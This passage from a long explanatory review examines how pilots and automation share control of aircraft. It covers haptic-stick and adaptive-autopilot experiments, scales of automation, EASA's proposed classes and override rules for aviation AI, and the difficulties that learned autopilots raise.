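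Five pilots later tried the system in a motion simulator at NASA's Langley Research Center. They rated the difficulty of each task on the Cooper-Harper scale, a standard ten-point scale for aircraft handling. Turbulence generally made the ratings slightly worse, but *Piloted Evaluation of the H-Mode, a Variable Autonomy Control System*, a paper on the tests, reports that the concept remained useful. All five pilots found the system easy or very easy to learn.

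The largest of these experiments compared three ways of flying. Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, in *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, had 24 pilots plan and fly routes over a fictitious island in a desktop simulator. Each pilot spent 12 hours on the study over two days and flew under all three conditions:

- In the manual condition, he flew by hand throughout, following a tunnel of rings on the display.
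- In the haptic condition, the automation flew each straight segment and released control at the end. He steered towards the next segment and pulled the trigger to engage the automation again.
- In the full automation condition, the aircraft followed the whole plan, and he made any changes by editing it.

While they flew, the pilots also did sums and watched for dots outside the window. The published results compare the haptic condition with one or both of the others, depending on the measure:

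| Measure | Manual | Haptic | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, on a 20-step scale | 16.6 | 12.5 | – |
| Effort, on a 20-step scale | 15.6 | 12.5 | – |
| Sums answered per minute | 3.4 | 4.3 | – |
| Average time to notice a failure | – | 26 seconds | 117 seconds |
| Pilots who preferred it for flying alone | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| Pilots who preferred it with the other tasks | 1 | 16 | 7 |

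The differences in mental workload and effort were statistically significant, but the difference in sums was not. The researchers also blanked the screens at intervals and asked the pilots about the flight. The pilots answered 67 per cent correctly in the haptic condition and 62 per cent with full automation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper gives no figures for how accurately the pilots flew.

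#### How much the failure test shows

On one flight per pilot, the automation switched off without an alert. With full automation, the aircraft kept turning in circles until the pilot noticed. In the haptic condition, the automation would not re-engage after a turn, so the pilot was likely to discover the failure when he pulled the trigger and nothing happened.

This is partly the benefit the designers had predicted, since a pilot who uses the automation regularly soon finds out when it has stopped working. But the failure in the test appeared just when the haptic pilots were using the controls. If the automation had stopped holding altitude halfway along a segment, as on Eastern 401, they would have been monitoring it much as the other group was, and the gap might have been smaller.

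The statistical evidence is also weaker than the averages suggest. The comparison used eight flights in each condition, and the times under full automation varied widely, with a standard deviation that was also 117 seconds. In a two-sided test that allows for the unequal spread, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6.5 per cent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

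The choice of conditions matters more for what pilots do today, because nobody in the study had a heading knob. To fly parallel to the planned route, a pilot in the full automation condition had to edit the plan, whereas an airline pilot would probably use heading select. The experiment therefore supports the haptic stick over reprogramming a route or flying by hand, but it did not compare the stick with heading select, which airline pilots would normally use.

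It is also unclear how experienced the pilots were. According to the paper's method section, they had 50 to 300 flying hours and were not qualified to fly on instruments, but the abstract describes them as instrument-rated. Goodrich and colleagues, in what appears to be an earlier account of the same study, also describe them as instrument-rated, with a fairly high number of hours. None of these descriptions fits airline pilots with years of practice on conventional automation.

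The study tested only part of the H-mode. Pilots used a trigger to hand control to the automation for a whole segment, so the results provide little evidence about pilots and automation pushing on the stick at the same time. Goodrich and colleagues wrote that flight tests were still needed to confirm that the full system was as easy to use in the air, particularly during take-off and landing.

### Force feedback without shared steering

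Later research has also used force feedback to tell pilots what an automatic protection is doing. Some aircraft have flight envelope protection, which alters the pilot's commands to keep the aircraft within limits such as its stalling angle. In *Flying by Feeling*, Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues argue that this can confuse pilots about which mode is active, even when lights or sounds alert them. They evaluated three haptic designs intended to let pilots feel the protection through the controls.

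This is a more modest use of the motorised stick than the H-mode. The protection can already change the pilot's command, and the stick makes the change easier to notice. The pilot can feel a force on her hand while looking elsewhere, but she has to look at the mode display to read a label.

Morcos, Saetti and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Body Haptic Cueing for Augmented Pilot Perception in Position/Velocity Tracking Tasks*, extended the idea beyond the stick by testing cues felt across the body in a helicopter simulator with virtual reality and motion. Pilots flew a precision hover and a slalom, with and without the cues, in good and poor visibility. *Evaluating the Impact of Haptic Cueing* (2025) also concerns helicopters, and the researchers hope that such cues could reduce workload and speed up training. The cues in this work inform the pilot but leave the steering to her, so the work cannot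 settle whether people and automation can safely steer together.

### Who has control when both are pushing

With a shared stick, the pilot may not know who or what is steering. On Aeroflot 593, the co-pilot could have felt the autopilot release the ailerons and mistaken it for something the boy was doing. Similarly, a pilot using the H-mode who feels a pull to the left may not know whether the automation is avoiding another aircraft or following a bend in the route, or whether a motor has failed.

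The H-mode's designers answer that the system always gives one side the main control. Goodrich and colleagues describe software, called an arbitration function, that manages the change between tight and loose rein. If the pilot pushes the stick firmly for long enough on a loose rein, she gets direct control back. If she is on a tight rein and clearly means to continue towards a hazard, the automation can resist less or stop resisting. The stick also feels different when the automation has the main control, so the pilot can tell the mode by touch.

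This works well when the pilot deliberately disagrees with the automation, because a pilot who persists can override it. It also avoids the conflict that occurred on China Airlines 140, because the H-mode's path-following automation can command the aircraft only by moving the stick and cannot separately trim against the pilot.

But the answer reintroduces modes into a system meant to make control more continuous. The pilot has to recognise a tight or loose rein from how the stick feels, and the software has to infer from her force whether she wants to take over, which it can do incorrectly. When the automation is holding a steady track, a large force gives the pilot direct control, but a moderate force only changes the direction and the climb or descent angle that the automation holds. This resembles control wheel steering. A pilot who leaned on the stick by accident could leave the aircraft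 in a steady descent, much as the captain of Eastern 401 may have done.

The pilot's authority has exceptions too. If she has too little time to react to a conflict, the automation can move to a safer course without her. It can also request to hand control back when it cannot interpret the situation, and she may not always be able to refuse. A system with these rules could still be safer than a conventional autopilot, but pilots would have to learn the exceptions. The 24-pilot experiment did not measure how often participants were wrong about who was steering.

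### Setting the limits for an adaptive autopilot

Another approach gives the pilot and the autopilot separate jobs so that they don't compete for the stick. In *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020) start from the idea that people may be better at recognising an unusual failure, while an autopilot can follow a command faster and more precisely. They tested one arrangement in which the pilot takes over after a failure, and another in which the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot adjusts how it does so.

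Both rely on a measure called capacity for manoeuvre, which is how much further the controls can move before they reach their limits. For one control surface:

remaining margin = 1 − (present deflection / maximum deflection)

An elevator that can move 20 degrees and is already at 15 has a margin of 0.25. At 20 degrees the margin is zero, and the aircraft can no longer respond to a further command in that direction. The elevators on China Airlines 140 came close to that point. If an aircraft has several control surfaces, its margin is that of the surface closest to its limit. To score a whole flight, Eraslan and colleagues take the root mean square (a kind of average) of the margin after the failure and divide it by a target. A score above 1 means that more control was in reserve than the designers asked for.

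#### Taking over after a failure

In the first arrangement, the pilot watches the margin and takes over when it starts to change abnormally fast. Eraslan and colleagues model her decision like this:

trigger = (rate of change of margin − usual rate) / (3 × usual spread)

The model smooths this number to allow for human delay, and the pilot takes over when it reaches 1 in either direction. The rate of change matters more than the margin because a failure can make the controls behave strangely long before they reach their limits.

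Fifteen people, including one airline pilot, tested the arrangement with a laptop and a joystick. The task was to keep a blue ball inside a moving orange circle, which represented keeping the aircraft's nose on target. An autopilot with fixed gains did this until a simulated failure made the aircraft respond more slowly and added a 0.2-second delay. A sound then signaled the participant to take over.

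| Alert to take over | Delay after failure | Tracking error | Rise in error around the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: autopilot alone | – | 478 | – |
| Immediate | 0 seconds | 354 | 82 |
| Set by the margin | 1.1 seconds | 348 | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |

The last column compares the error in the ten seconds before the failure and the ten seconds after it. On average, people who took over at the time set by the margin had 27 per cent less tracking error than the autopilot alone. Their error was almost the same as with an immediate alert, but the changeover was smoother.

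In a milder failure, tested on only three people, taking over also reduced the tracking error, but the timing made no clear difference to the changeover. The evidence for waiting for the margin therefore comes from one kind of failure in a simple tracking task. The comparison with the autopilot also favours the human, because the autopilot could not adjust to the changed aircraft.

Flying alone, the autopilot kept the largest control margin because it used the controls too little to correct the error. A large margin is useful only if the aircraft is on its intended course. The published margins in this experiment, roughly 7 to 9, are higher than the formula allows, so they are probably on a different scale and only their order is of much use.

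#### Staying out of the steering

In the second arrangement, the autopilot is adaptive, meaning it changes its own gains in flight. It compares the aircraft's response with a model of how the aircraft should respond and uses the difference to adjust its commands. The manufacturer would fix the equations for changing the gains, rather than the gains themselves as on today's airliners.

The pilot sets a number, *μ*, that tells the autopilot how firmly to hold the controls back from their limits. Beyond a chosen threshold, the command becomes:

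command = (requested deflection + *μ* × threshold) / (1 + *μ*)

Suppose the limit is 3 units, the threshold is 2.25, and the autopilot requests 2.85. With *μ* at 0, it gets the full 2.85, leaving 5 per cent of the travel unused. With *μ* at 1, it gets 2.55, leaving 15 per cent, and with *μ* at 20, it gets about 2.28, leaving 24 per cent. A higher setting keeps more control for the next emergency, but the aircraft follows its commanded path less closely. The pilot chooses the setting and, if they understand the failure well, can also enter an estimate of its severity.

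Ten people from the first experiment tried this on a simulated F-16 fighter. Two failures reduced the effectiveness of its controls to 20 per cent of normal and then to 15 per cent. The participants set *μ* with a lever on the joystick and never steered.

With their settings, the control margin averaged 1.16 times the target, compared with 0.81 for the same type of autopilot with *μ* fixed at 50. The autopilot had to relax its commands by only 0.25 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent with the fixed setting. After the first failure, the error in following the altitude rose by 0.0051 units, compared with 0.10 with the fixed setting. Adding an estimate of severity reduced the rise to 0.0036.

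The paper also reports much larger errors for two other autopilots. But their altitude errors before any failure were about 4,000 times those of the arrangement with the human, which suggests that the errors were not measured against the same target. The fixed setting of 50 is the better comparison, because its error before the failure was the same as that of the arrangement with the human.

Even that comparison is flawed, because the participants could choose only values from 1 to 20 and their choices were compared with a setting none of them could have picked. A fixed value of 10 might have done nearly as well. The researchers had also taught them the best setting for each single failure, and coloured lines on the screen showed how severe each new failure was. The participants still had to judge what to do when two failures combined, because the settings for single failures no longer worked,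 but a computer might have learned or calculated that too.

Neither experiment tested whether a pilot can notice and diagnose a failure, although the architecture depends on the pilot to do this. In both, a sound announced the failure, and in the second, the computer also supplied the severity estimate, with an error of 0.2. Eraslan and colleagues tested the arrangements separately, so their results don't show which is better. They call the work a first step and recommend larger studies in realistic simulators, with people of varying flying experience.

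#### Choosing where to land

The division of work is clearer when the person knows something the sensors cannot detect. *Mixed-Initiative Control of a Roadable Air Vehicle for Non-Pilots* (Dorneich, Letsu-Dake and colleagues, 2015) applied the horse comparison to a vehicle that can drive on roads and land vertically. Its sensors could find obstacles at a landing site but could not tell firm ground from mud. In the shared condition, the automation flew the approach and the person decided whether to land. If the person did not answer, the vehicle did not land.

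In this arrangement, the person's decisions and the automation's steering don't compete for the same control, so it is easier to understand who has authority than with a shared stick. Six people without flight training tried manual control, full automation and the shared arrangement in a simulator. The researchers concluded that sharing control had the benefits of the other two without their drawbacks.

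The design of the experiment made part of that result likely. Of the 16 landings in each condition, four were on unstable ground that the sensors could not recognise, one had an obstacle that they missed, and one had a false alarm. An automated vehicle that followed its sensors would make the wrong decision in those six landings. The trials show that a person can be useful when the automation lacks information, but a sensor that recognised unstable ground would have removed four of the six errors.

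## Scales of automation and Europe's classes of AI for aviation

The roadable vehicle in the last of those experiments split the work by task, with the person judging the ground and the automation flying. Engineers have tried since the 1970s to put such divisions on a common scale, partly to compare designs. The 30-degree turn around a storm is a fair test of any such scale because it is clear who does what. The pilot chooses the heading, and the autopilot sets the bank angle, moves the ailerons and holds the altitude.

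### One number from 1 to 10

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew up the best-known scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Its ten levels differ in who works out the options, who picks one, and what the computer tells the person. The right-hand column below applies each level to the storm.

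| Level | Division of work | At the storm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to handing it over for the computer to carry out | She picks 30 degrees left and the autopilot turns |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | It lists detours to the left and right |
| 3 | It also suggests one, which the person need not follow | It marks the left detour as better |
| 4 | It selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | It picks 30 degrees left and she decides whether to fly it |
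| 5 | It carries out its selection if the person approves | It turns when she presses "accept" |
| 6 | It tells the person in time to stop it | It turns in 30 seconds unless she cancels |
| 7 | It does the whole job and always reports afterwards | It turns, then shows her the new heading |
| 8 | It reports afterwards only if asked | It turns, and she has to look up why |
| 9 | It reports afterwards only if it decides to | It may or may not mention the turn |
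| 10 | It decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | It may ignore the storm without telling her |

The heading knob fits level 1, since the pilot does all the choosing before she hands over the turn. But the autopilot chooses the bank angle. It banks to 25 degrees without proposing that angle first, and her instruments show the bank once it has begun, so the bank belongs at about level 7. Averaging the two levels gives 4, which would wrongly describe the autopilot as picking a detour and leaving her to fly it.

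When the pilot of an A320 in a managed descent pulls the heading knob, the autopilot also drops the computed descent and sets a vertical speed, which it then shows on the mode display. The pilot didn't ask for this change of pitch mode, so it needs a separate rating, which is again level 7.

The bottom of the scale has also shifted. In a version published in 2000, level 1 means the computer gives no help and the person makes every decision and takes every action. Turning the heading knob, one of the most ordinary ways of using an autopilot, no longer fits there, because the autopilot turns the aircraft. It doesn't fit higher up either, because from level 2 onwards the computer supplies the options, whereas the pilot thought of 30 degrees left herself.

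### Four functions

That later version appeared in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. Their main proposal was to give each function in a task its own level of automation, instead of one level for the whole system. The functions were gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting.

This suits the heading change much better. The pilot makes the decision, and the automation does nearly all of the work of carrying it out. A system that recommended a detour for her to fly by hand would have the opposite profile, although the two might score similarly on a single scale.

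The difficulty returns inside the word "deciding", because an autopilot works in layers and each layer has decisions of its own:

| Function | For the heading | For the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The radar detects the storm; the crew asks the controller for clearance | Sensors measure heading and attitude |
| Analysing it | The pilot judges how far left is enough | The autopilot subtracts the present heading from the target |
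| Deciding | The pilot picks 30 degrees left | The autopilot picks 25 degrees of bank |
| Acting | The autopilot turns the aircraft | The servos move the ailerons |

The model can describe the turn accurately if it has one column per quantity, but it then needs more columns for altitude and thrust and is no longer a quick summary.

Some evidence suggests that the four functions matter for safety. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation generally improved performance while it worked and worsened performance when it failed. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting the action. The heading knob leaves the choice of direction to the pilot, which is a reason to prefer it to a system that chooses the detour itself.

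Even a complete table does not record what the crew believes. A correct detour and the flight of Korean Air Lines 007 would get the same entries, because in both the autopilot was holding a heading, but the crew of flight 007 presumably thought it was following the route. The table also does not record timing. A pilot who arms the return to the route has made a decision that may not take effect for five minutes, and the autopilot stays in the old mode until then.

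### High control and high automation together

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, more automation means less for the person to decide. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejected that trade-off in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He put human control and computer automation on separate axes and argued that designers should usually aim for high levels of both. A digital camera, one of his examples, sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer chooses the picture and can change the settings.

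The heading knob belongs in the same corner, where human control and automation are both high. The pilot precisely controls the direction, and the autopilot does almost all the steering. If she flew by hand, her control would still be high but automation would be low. Aeroflot 593 fits the opposite corner well, where both are low. After the autopilot released the ailerons, it no longer controlled the roll, and neither pilot realised that he had to.

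China Airlines 140 is harder to place on the diagram. Both autopilots were engaged and the first officer was moving the elevators, so automation and human control both look high, yet this combination led to the crash. Shneiderman could reply that control means being able to get the result one wants, so the first officer had very little. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the diagram less useful to a designer, who has to know how an override will turn out before she can place the design on it. The diagram also doesn't show whether the person and the automation are acting on different quantities, as with the heading knob, or opposing each other on the same one.

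Shneiderman's practical advice is easier to apply. He asks for a continuous display of what the system is doing, informative feedback, and actions that are quick, incremental and reversible. Using the heading knob is quick and incremental, but it isn't fully reversible on a descending A320, because pushing the knob back in restores the route without restoring the managed descent.

### Europe's classes

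Regulators, by contrast, use classes to decide how much a developer has to prove. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by the AI's relationship with the human user. Most levels have sublevels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest concept paper, describes them in more detail. The right-hand column again uses the storm as its example.

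| Level | What the AI does | At the storm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | It checks the radar data for sensor faults |
| 1A | Sharpens what the person perceives | It highlights the storm on the radar |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | It recommends 30 degrees left and she turns the knob |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts to help the person reach her goal | She asks for 30 degrees left and it flies the turn |
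| 2B, collaboration | Pursues a goal it shares with the person | They agree to pass on the left; it picks the headings and she can change them |
| 3A | Decides and acts; a person steps in when alerted | It flies the detour, and someone on the ground hears only of problems |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | It flies the detour |

Strictly, today's heading select has no EASA level, because the classes apply to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, not to traditional programs in which engineers write every rule. A learned system that did the same job on the pilot's instruction would fit best in Level 2A. EASA's scale thus has a class for the arrangement missing from the 2000 scale, in which the person decides and the machine carries out the decision.

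The classes describe only the AI, but a cockpit also contains conventional automation. Suppose an AI adviser suggests a detour, the pilot presses "accept", and an ordinary flight management computer flies it. The adviser alone looks like Level 1B, because it only recommends. But the pilot is supervising an aircraft that plans a detour and flies it once she approves, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The risk of pressing "accept" without checking is much the same whether or not the computer flying the detour uses AI.

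#### Where the rule stands

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says it is meant to help the industry prepare for Levels 1 and 2. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation.

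Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that covers it for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The comment period ended on 12 August. A concept paper describes a regulator's thinking about future rules and imposes no duties.

EASA's timetable has slipped a long way. In an early road map, described in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, the agency planned final rules for Levels 1 and 2 by 2026, and saw potential for large airliners with a single pilot by 2030 and fully autonomous ones by 2035. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, says EASA now expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050.

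#### The power to override

EASA wrote the proposal to apply the part of the European Union's AI Act on high-risk systems, which includes Article 14, on human oversight. Under that article, according to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, people must be able to monitor the system, understand its limits, decide not to use it, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it. EASA told Halldale that explainability and human-centred design should ensure that operators "can safely intervene when necessary". Its earlier guidance for Levels 1 and 2 includes an example in which the crew can override the system and disconnect it at any time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper*.

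Pilots want this written more firmly. African Pilot (2026) reported that their organisations insist human override must remain possible at all times. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, goes further and objects to any rule that could be read as giving AI operational authority, "even limited", where safety is at stake. This position would be hard to reconcile with Level 2B, in which the AI can select and carry out actions itself. It might also conflict with Level 2A, depending on whether choosing a bank angle counts as authority.

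The crew of China Airlines 140 could override the autopilot, but the danger arose while the first officer was doing so. A learned autopilot would therefore need both an override and an equivalent of the current certification rule against hazards during an override. EASA seems aware of the gap. In its September paper, it lists both override and recovery as parts of a workable human role, and adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

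The ability to override is also less useful at Level 3A, where the person intervenes only after an alert. If the system doesn't detect its own mistake, it won't alert the person. On Aeroflot 593, an A310 designed this way would have given no more warning than the real one did. One answer in the new concept paper is "delegated oversight", in which a separate system does the monitoring. That system would have to be independent enough not to make the same mistake.

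#### Notice of who holds which task

The duty to tell the user who is doing what depends on the class. In EASA's 2024 guidance for Levels 1 and 2, cooperation follows a task allocation fixed in advance, and the user gets feedback on the system's decisions and actions. In collaboration, the person and the AI can reassign tasks as they work, so they need to communicate and share an understanding of the situation. According to a blog summary, 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, draft clause DS.AI.170 in the 2025 proposal covers explainability, shared awareness and dynamic task allocation.

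A fixed division of tasks between pilot and autopilot is a considerable advantage when changing heading. When HDG SEL appears, a trained pilot knows that she chooses the heading and the autopilot controls the bank, because the division is the same on every flight. If the AI could also take over the choice of heading when it judged her to be busy, she could no longer tell from the label alone whether she or the AI had last chosen the heading. The display would also have to show each handover, even if the aircraft never changed direction.

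### What changes if the automation has learned to fly

An engineer wrote the rule for the bank command in conventional heading select. In a learned system, training sets it. In simplified form:

conventional: bank command = *k* × (target heading − present heading)

learned: bank command = *f*(sensor readings, target heading; *θ*)

Here *f* is a neural network and *θ* are its weights, perhaps millions of numbers, which training adjusts until the network scores well on some measure. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and a pilot couldn't tell from reading them how the aircraft will turn.

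The learned autopilot's weights need not change in flight. EASA told Halldale that its proposal does not permit learning during operations in certified environments. Developers must retrain the system on the ground and introduce each update through a controlled, documented process. Between updates, the learned autopilot would therefore follow a fixed rule, as a conventional one does, but an update could change its behaviour in ways that no engineer had written down. The adaptive autopilot that Eraslan and colleagues tested adjusts its gains in flight, so the proposal would probably not permit it if EASA classed it as AI.

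#### A target the pilot can set

The target heading appears in the second formula only because a designer put it there. Suppose the developers train a network to reach the destination with this measure:

score = −fuel burned − *w* × time in turbulence

The network may fly around storms very well, but it has no input for "30 degrees left". A pilot who disagrees with it can only switch it off, unless the designers have kept a conventional mode beneath it. To give her a heading knob, they have to add the target as an input and reward the network for reaching it:

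score = −(heading error) − *c* × (rate of roll)

Details that engineers once wrote into the rules must then go into the inputs or the training. For example, an active heading select turns the aircraft in the direction the pilot winds the knob. A network that receives only the present and target headings can't do this, because it gets the same numbers whichever way the pilot winds it. The designers would have to think of this before training and include the knob's direction as an input.

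A network is also harder to test than the conventional bank command, which depends only on the difference between the current and selected headings. An engineer can check that command by algebra or by trying all 360 whole-degree heading differences. A network might treat a turn from 090 to 060 differently from a turn from 200 to 170, although both are 30 degrees to the left, so the tests would have to cover pairs of headings. There are 129,600 whole-degree pairs, and ten values each of speed, bank, wind and altitude bring the total to about 1.3 billion cases. A computer running a thousand simulated turns a second would finish in 15 days. With three more quantities at ten values each, it would need about 41 years, and would still have tested nothing between the chosen values.

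EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that EASA instead requires developers to declare the conditions the system is built for, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test how well the system handles cases outside that data. This gives reasonable grounds for expecting the autopilot to turn the aircraft well, but the pilot still has no rule she can learn, such as "the autopilot takes the shorter way".

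#### Modes it can display

A conventional autopilot is in heading select mode because a variable in its software has a particular value, and the display can show that variable. A single network trained to do everything may contain nothing that corresponds to the variable. If the display shows HDG because the pilot pressed the HDG switch, it shows what she requested, which doesn't count as an indication of the mode under the US certification rule.

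Designers could train a separate network for each mode and use ordinary software to switch between them, so that the label would at least identify the network in use. They could also add a simple check that sounds an alert if the aircraft is not within 2 degrees of the target 45 seconds after starting the 30-degree turn. This check would not rely on the label, which was wrong on Aeroflot 593.

EASA asks for "operational explainability", which means giving the user the right information at the right moment. For a pilot in a turn, that is probably a line on the map showing where the aircraft will be in the next few minutes. She would have little use at that moment for an explanation of why the network chose its bank angle.

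#### A predictable return to the plan

When the pilot presses LNAV after a detour, she expects to rejoin the route she left, but a learned planner might have found a better one in the meantime. Even if the new route is faster and safe, the turn could surprise her, as it might after a mistyped direct-to. The planner can avoid this by keeping the old route until she accepts a replacement, but she then has another item to check.

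Many of these problems shrink if the learned component does not steer the aircraft. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists in-flight uses of AI that include detecting other traffic and recognising a runway from camera images. A learned camera system could supply the runway's position to a conventional autopilot, which would keep its knobs, modes and capture rules. The camera system could still get the runway's position wrong, but the pilot could turn away with heading select, as she does now.

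### Early systems

The Swedish Gripen E fighter gave one of the clearest recent demonstrations of learned steering with a pilot on board. In June 2025 its manufacturer, Saab, announced that Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, had controlled the aircraft on flights that began in late May. Centaur flew manoeuvres for long-range air combat and cued the pilot to fire. The AI chose the path, while the pilot kept the decision about weapons. This is almost the reverse of using the heading knob, where the pilot chooses the path and the autopilot does the manoeuvring. The flights showed that such a system can steer a real aircraft, but the announcement included no measurements of how well the pilots could predict its turns or redirect it partway through one, which an airline pilot would need to know.

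Civil developers have mostly started at the other end of the scale, with systems that give advice. FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, was among the ten finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026. It is named after a decision method that airline crews use: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. According to AVweb, the system helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and Kairós says that "The pilot remains the decision-maker". At the storm, it might set out the left and right detours with the fuel for each, and the pilot would then turn the same knob as before, which looks like Level 1B. These are the company's own claims, and attendees chose the medal winners by vote, so the competition is not evidence that crews decide better with the system.

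For airliners with a single pilot, *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a Chinese review of its research group's work, recommends a predictable intelligent cockpit that leaves final control with the pilot, a ground station that shares information and responsibility, and dynamic allocation of functions. Predictability and dynamic allocation conflict, because a pilot can predict a fixed division of work more easily than one that changes with her workload. In the group's experiments on trust in automated driving, a better understanding between person and machine as a team helped people adjust their trust. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to a pilot flying alone, who can't pull over when unsure of the automation, as a driver often can.
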